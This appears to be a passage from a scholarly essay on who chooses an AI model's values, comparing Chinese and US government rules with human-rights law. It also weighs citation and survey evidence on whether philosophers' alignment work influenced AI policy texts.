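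| Chinese measures, 2023 | Four Chinese laws, Core Socialist Values | Public services in mainland China |
| US order, 2025 | Executive order of December 2020 | Models that federal agencies buy |

### May a government choose a model's values?

If governments don't decide what an assistant should say about the Korean War, its developer will. This is a good argument for some public control, and it is strongest where the government is the customer. A ministry can insist on an accurate chatbot, just as it can choose its own reference books. In 1991 the US Supreme Court let the government fund family-planning clinics on condition that the funded projects gave no advice on abortion. But in 2013 it struck down a rule requiring groups that received money to fight AIDS abroad to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the rule reached beyond the programme the government was funding.

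The US order resembles the 1991 case as long as it affects only the models that agencies use. It is closer to the 2013 case if a company sells the same model to everybody and trains it to meet one buyer's requirements. A vendor could avoid this by giving agencies a separately configured version, leaving other customers unaffected.

Governments can also appeal to self-determination, which both human-rights covenants of 1966 recognise in their first article. A country whose people rely on models built in California has a legitimate interest in whether those models understand its history and languages. India's guidelines recommend local data for this reason, and that seems unobjectionable. China's argument for socialist values is weaker. It can reasonably cite sovereignty when an American official objects to its measures, but not when a Chinese citizen does, because the covenants give the right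 to peoples and Chinese citizens cannot vote out the party that chose the values.

Elections help less than one might hope, because Gabriel's worry about domination applies to a majority as well as to a party. People who lose an election still have to use the assistants that the winners have regulated. National values can also change quickly, without a vote in Congress. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 made advancing equity a goal of AI policy, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Constitutional morality is a better model because it binds both the government and the majority to commitments they cannot easily change.

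The human rights objection is more specific. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek and receive information. States may limit this freedom to protect other people's rights and reputations, national security, public order, health or morals, but the list does not include a nation's image. In 2011 the UN committee that monitors the covenant said that states may not penalise opinions about historical facts. China has not ratified the covenant and is not bound by it, but the Universal Declaration protects the same freedom. The State Administration for Market Regulation's standard can affect users directly, because it instructs providers to suspend people who repeatedly enter "illegal or unhealthy information".

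Democracies also restrict what people may say about the past. Germany and France punish Holocaust denial, and the European Court of Human Rights has usually allowed such laws. A defender of China could cite these laws, and the comparison would be fair up to a point. But they suppress a proven falsehood that people use to stir up hatred of Jews, whereas a rule that protects the nation's image can suppress true statements and protects those who wrote it.

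A model can also be used in countries where the laws that shaped it do not apply. Article 20 of the Chinese measures lets the authorities block foreign services that do not comply. The measures do not apply to services with no public users in mainland China, so they do not require companies to export socialist values, but they may still have that effect. The tests apply to a model's own answers, so the easiest way to pass is to train the approved answers into the model. DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, and a student in Nairobi who runs a copy may get the Chinese government's account of the Korean War without knowing it.

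Other developers can undo some of this by retraining the model. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. The student doesn't have the money or expertise to do the same, and if she uses Perplexity's version, she gets values that Perplexity chose. A rule requiring developers to publish which subjects they had trained a model to handle in a particular way to satisfy a government would help her more, because she could then check the model's answers on those subjects elsewhere. The Chinese standard requires providers to tell users about a service's limitations, but a student who runs the model on her own computer has no provider.

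## Evidence that philosophers' alignment analyses did or did not shape policy

President Trump's July 2025 order on language models sets part of an alignment target but cites no work on alignment. The officials who drafted it may never have read any, or they may have read a good deal and seen no reason to mention it. Most policy texts on AI values leave it similarly unclear whether their drafters had read such work.

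Suppose a government guideline and a philosopher's article both conclude that AI should respect human rights. There are four likely explanations:

- *borrowing by policy*: the officials read the article, or something based on it;
- *common sources*: the officials and the philosopher had both read the Universal Declaration of Human Rights;
- *separate growth*: the officials started from data-protection law and the philosopher from Rawls, and they ended up in much the same place;
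- *borrowing by philosophers*: the philosopher read the guideline.

Each explanation predicts different evidence.

| Explanation | Dates | Citations | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowing by policy | Philosophy came first | Policy texts that cite research cite alignment philosophy | Policy texts repeat its unusual distinctions, such as intentions versus interests |
| Common sources | Either order | Both cite the same earlier works | Both repeat ideas from those works |
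| Separate growth | Either order | Neither cites the other, and their sources differ | Similar only in broad ideas |
| Borrowing by philosophers | Policy came first | Philosophers cite policy texts | Philosophers repeat principles from policy |

These explanations can all be true at once, because different policy texts, and different parts of the same text, can have different sources. In one treaty, the idea of dignity could come from human rights law and the concern about losing control of AI from alignment researchers.

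### Dates and earlier alignment writing

Gabriel's article reached the journal on 22 February 2020, too late to have influenced the EU guidelines of April 2019 or the OECD Recommendation of May 2019. But others had discussed alignment targets before him. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) compared this target with doing what is morally right, and with following humanity's extrapolated wishes only where morality permits. The book was a bestseller, so the people drafting the texts in 2018 could easily have read it. Stuart Russell had also been writing about value alignment for several years, although his book on it, *Human Compatible*, came out in October 2019, after the EU and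 OECD texts.

The EU group and the OECD wrote late enough to have borrowed from Bostrom, but the content of their texts makes this unlikely. Bostrom took extrapolated wishes seriously because people's present wishes may reflect ignorance or prejudice, and a powerful machine could make those mistakes permanent. A drafter who shared that worry would probably have written something about AI following mistaken values. The OECD instead lists values such as privacy and dignity as if the only task were to respect them. Its website does seem to have taken a phrase about value alignment from the Asilomar principles, but without raising the question of which values to choose.

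### Alignment philosophy in the reference lists

The reference lists of the main policy texts give little evidence that policy borrowed from philosophers' work on alignment. The clearest exception is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which cites at least three works on pluralistic alignment, the study of how AI can serve people whose values differ. That topic is close to Gabriel's question about fair ways to choose an alignment target.

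| Document | Works on alignment targets | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation (preamble), 2019 | None | Universal Declaration, earlier OECD instruments |
| UNESCO background paper, 2020 | None by Gabriel, Bostrom or Russell | Dozens of AI codes, legal and ethical scholarship |
| Explanatory report to the Framework Convention, 2024 | None among the AI texts it lists | Texts by governments and international organisations |
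| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | At least three | Research on AI capabilities and risks |

The exception is limited, because the safety reports advise governments without proposing rules. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), was designed to address three questions: what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses, and what techniques could reduce them. None of these concerned which values a system should follow. The 2026 edition is narrower, concentrating on risks from the most capable systems. It is meant to complement other assessments that consider human rights, fairness and privacy, including the work of the UN's scientific panel. The citations show that research on whose values count has reached governments' advisers, but not that any government has acted on it.

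### Does silence prove anything?

Recommendations and treaties may rarely cite research, in which case the absence of citations to Gabriel or Bostrom would be weak evidence that their work had no influence. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to check how often such documents cite research. It analyses about 17.5 million documents in Overton, a database that collects policy documents and uses software to detect what they cite.

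Only 7.7 per cent of the documents cited any scholarly work. The share was 4.7 per cent for governments, 20.9 per cent for intergovernmental organisations and 31.0 per cent for think tanks. Documents on law were among the least likely to cite research, and documents on law and politics were more likely to refer to other policy documents. These figures are probably a little low, because the software counts only works it can match to a standard digital identifier, which many books lack. Even so, the objection is right about the typical policy text.

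A missing citation is weaker evidence that a text's drafters did not use alignment philosophy if drafters rarely cite what they use. As a rough calculation, suppose the starting probability of use is 50 per cent, and drafters who did not use it would never cite it. If those who used it would cite it one time in five, which is close to the rate at which intergovernmental documents cite any research at all, finding no citation lowers the probability of use only to about 44 per cent. If they would cite it four times in five, the probability falls to about 17 per cent.

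The low rate suits the OECD Recommendation and the Framework Convention. The high rate better suits UNESCO's background paper and the draft by the EU's expert group, because both cite scholarship. Neither mentions alignment philosophers, which is therefore fairly good evidence that the drafters did not rely on them.

### The research that AI policy uses

AI policy does use research. In *How does scientific research influence policymaking?*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 10,000 AI policy documents and over 1.6 million links between them and research articles. They found that social science supports policy in many areas and that natural science is becoming more important. They also found that much of the influence is indirect, mainly through intergovernmental organisations. For example, a ministry might cite an OECD report that cites a study of hiring software.

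Philosophers are at a disadvantage in influencing AI policy. In *Mapping science in artificial intelligence policy development*, Cabral and Salles-Filho (2024) found that research cited in AI policy comes mostly from high-impact journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. Gabriel published in *Minds and Machines*, a specialist philosophy journal that few officials are likely to read.

Asatani, Iwata and colleagues (2025), in *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy*, found that intergovernmental organisations had directly cited only 0.71 per cent of papers published since 2015. The chance rose above 10 per cent if one of a paper's authors already had at least eight papers cited in policy. Influence was less concentrated in AI than in climate science. The most influential authors, who together account for 30 per cent of the papers cited in policy, made up 0.62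 per cent of cited authors in climate modelling and 3.5 per cent in data science and AI. AI policy thus had no small circle of established advisers who could have admitted or excluded alignment philosophers.

Indirect links were much more common, with chains of citations connecting 93.3 per cent of papers to policy. This figure is much weaker evidence of influence than it seems, because Asatani and colleagues let the links in a chain run in either direction. For example, Gabriel's article and UNESCO's background paper both cite a survey of AI ethics codes by Anna Jobin and colleagues. By this measure, that shared source would put his article only two steps from UNESCO policy even if nobody at UNESCO had ever opened it.

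Comparing wording might detect influence that leaves no citation. Jin and Yan (2025), in a Chinese-language study of how academic papers influence policy, compared AI papers and policy texts from 2010 to 2024 by direct mentions and by the similarity of their topics and sentences. Only a few papers scored highly, and a paper's influence varied considerably with the measure used. Similarity cannot show who borrowed from whom, but if policy texts had been repeating large amounts of research without citing it, a method like this should have found more of it.

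### Four surveys of ethics documents

Surveys of AI ethics documents show which ideas had spread by the time governments were writing their principles. The best known is *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by Jobin and colleagues, who searched the web and followed references from one document to the next until April 2019, then coded the 84 documents they found by hand. Thilo Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) compared 22 major guidelines, leaving out purely national ones unless they had international influence.

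Jessica Fjeld of Harvard told the Berkman Klein Center (2020) that she took up the subject because she seemed to be hearing about new AI principles "every other day" and could not tell how similar they were. In *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, Fjeld, Achten and colleagues compared 36 prominent documents and sorted 47 principles into eight themes. In 2023, Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues published the largest of the four surveys, which sorted the principles in 200 documents into 17 groups. The percentages below for Hagendorff's survey come from a summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*.

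| Survey | Documents | Most common themes | Nearest theme to alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues, 2019 | 84 | Transparency (87%), justice and fairness (81%), avoiding harm (71%) | Beneficence (49%) |
| Hagendorff, 2019 | 22 | Privacy (82%), fairness (82%), accountability (77%) | Human oversight and control (54%) |
| Fjeld and colleagues, 2020 | 36 | Fairness (100%), privacy (97%), accountability (97%) | Promotion of human values (69%) |
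| Corrêa and colleagues, 2023 | 200 | Transparency (83%), reliability and safety (78%), fairness (76%) | "Human-centeredness/alignment" |

None of the surveys gives alignment its own heading. Jobin and colleagues mention aligning AI with human values as one of several ways to do good. Corrêa and colleagues group alignment with human-centredness and call the group a catch-all, because many documents use it for whatever people happen to value, such as freedom or privacy. The OECD uses "human-centred values" in the same way. The philosophers' work starts from the observation that people value different things, which this usage does not address.

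Human rights were much more visible. Fjeld and colleagues found that 64 per cent of their 36 documents mentioned human rights, though only five used them as the overall framework. This fits drafters and philosophers using shared sources better than it fits drafters borrowing from alignment philosophy, but it also shows that many drafters who mentioned human rights law made little use of it.

The surveys are seriously limited as historical evidence because they record what documents contain, not where it came from. If 150 documents call for fairness, the drafters may have thought of it independently or copied it from earlier documents. A short passage on alignment could also have been counted under a broad category such as safety. Still, if comparing alignment targets had become a standard part of AI ethics, at least one of the four teams should have needed a separate category for it.

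### Ethics and safety as separate fields

Researchers often divide work on AI's harms into AI ethics, which focuses on fairness, accountability and present injustice, and AI safety, which focuses on controlling very capable systems and includes most technical work on alignment. Many of the scholars who advised governments on values came from AI ethics. If the two fields hardly mix, it is more plausible that policy ideas about values developed separately from philosophers' work on alignment.

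Two recent studies tried to measure the division. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined that field's concerns with those of its own. The model classified 95.4 per cent of the papers as "disengagement". Of the remaining 163, it classified 72 as acknowledging the other field without really combining the two, 59 as trying to connect them, and 32 as attacking the other side.

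The 95.4 per cent figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because a paper gets the lowest score for engagement simply by never mentioning the other field, whereas Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the disagreement. Neither a researcher who tests whether a loan program treats women fairly nor a safety researcher who is trying to stop a robot from knocking over vases has any particular reason to discuss the other's field. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the fields share several problems, including transparency and weak governance, so researchers had plenty to discuss.

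Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship in 6,442 papers on ethics or safety from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They reported that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field, and that 5 per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the fields.

That 83.1 per cent seems to leave out authors who have worked on both safety and ethics, who are among the people who matter most here. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' collaborations, and 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers', were within their own field. The three percentages are exactly consistent if the calculation ignores these mixed authors, who make up 51 per cent of the authors with at least two papers. But the study counts an author as mixed if their papers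 contain even one keyword from each field, so a safety researcher who once wrote about "fairness" may qualify. The division is real, but its size depends heavily on how one treats mixed authors.

Philosophers of alignment also work between ethics and safety research, since they ask an ethical question about a problem that safety researchers defined. Technical researchers have not always taken up that question. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) examined 94 influential alignment papers, starting from four widely cited ones on training models with human feedback, and found that the question of whose values to use remained under-examined. The choice of starting papers probably tilted the sample towards engineering. Even so, an official could have read many of the best-known alignment papers without coming across the philosophers' debate.

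None of these studies covers policy texts, and most of their evidence dates from after 2019. They make it more plausible that the ethicists who advised the EU ignored alignment philosophy, but the EU group's own records are better evidence. The records show that its members knew about the alignment problem, so the separation in that case was partly a choice.

### What philosophers took from policy

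The evidence that policy shaped philosophers' analyses is much firmer. Gabriel turns to governments and international bodies for evidence of an overlapping consensus, and observes that international law has codified rights to basic goods. He also cites a 2019 report by the UN Secretary-General when he suggests that human rights might curb the risks of digital technology. Prabhakaran and colleagues, including Gabriel, later used the UN's principles on business and human rights to work out what AI companies owe people.

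Gabriel mistakenly credits the OECD with the EU expert group's four principles, which makes the agreement look broader than it was. Forty-two governments adopted the OECD's principles in May 2019, but the EU list came from 52 advisers and no government had formally adopted it. Gabriel also presents the four principles and the survey by Jobin and colleagues as two initiatives whose convergence is promising. But the survey's 84 documents included the EU group's guidelines, so he was partly counting the same evidence twice.

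The four principles had also come largely from philosophers, by way of medical ethics. When Gabriel cited the list as a sign of convergence in policy, he was partly citing other philosophers. He knew about the connection, since a footnote in his article mentions medical ethics. The mistake does little to weaken his conclusion, because he was cautious about claiming a consensus.

Shared citations are the best direct evidence that Gabriel and the policy texts drew on common sources. Gabriel and the EU group both cite Beauchamp and Childress, as well as Floridi and colleagues. Gabriel and UNESCO's background paper both cite Jobin's survey and Mittelstadt's criticism of principles. But the EU group took a list of principles from these works, while Gabriel asked whether the list showed real agreement. His six targets came from elsewhere, mainly from computer scientists such as Russell and from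 moral philosophy, so borrowing from policy explains only the part of his article about consensus.

Other scholars also draw on policy texts. The OECD's web page *OECD.AI in academic journals and papers* lists academic works that cite its AI principles, definitions and data. One article on the list, from December 2025, credits the OECD and UNESCO texts with "high-level normative alignment". That phrase appears to mean agreement among governments' norms, not whether an AI system follows them. Counting uses of the word "alignment" in policy writing would therefore considerably overstate philosophers' influence.

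### Philosophers without alignment philosophy

Philosophers nonetheless influenced AI policy. They helped to write the EU, UNESCO and Montréal texts, and brought in ideas from medical ethics, the philosophy of technology and Ubuntu. But none of these texts weighs whether a system should follow a user's intentions or serve the user's interests and then argues for one of these targets.

Alignment researchers also influenced policy without the philosophers' analysis. The Bletchley Declaration's phrase "human intent" probably came from technical work and does not address which alignment target is morally right, so it is poor evidence that philosophical work like Gabriel's had reached governments.

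Membership lists are also likely to overstate what ethicists achieved. In *When There's no Fun in Funding*, Herzog, Hoijtink and colleagues give an example, based on a real case, of an assistant professor of law who refused to be the ethics adviser to a surveillance project because she thought it violated human rights. She later discovered that the project had listed her anyway and had won its grant. In another of their examples, a doctoral student joins a project on AI in government after hearing that the team will carry out his ethical recommendations, but his colleagues ignore them. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh similarly complained that the EU group's ethicists were a "fig leaf".

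The 2026 safety report is a good test of philosophers' influence because its writers included the philosophers Carina Prunkl and Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Prunkl, one of the two lead writers, has published on AI and human autonomy, and the report has a section on risks to autonomy. Kasirzadeh, a member of the writing group, had earlier written with Gabriel about aligning language models with human values. Bengio and colleagues state that the writing team had full discretion over the content, so the two had a better opportunity to shape the report than an adviser whose comments officials could ignore. The section on autonomy may owe something to Prunkl's work, but it could also draw on medical ethics, where autonomy is one of the oldest subjects. To find out whether Kasirzadeh brought in the philosophers' question of whose values to follow, a historian would need the report's successive drafts and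 the comments of the government nominees who reviewed them.
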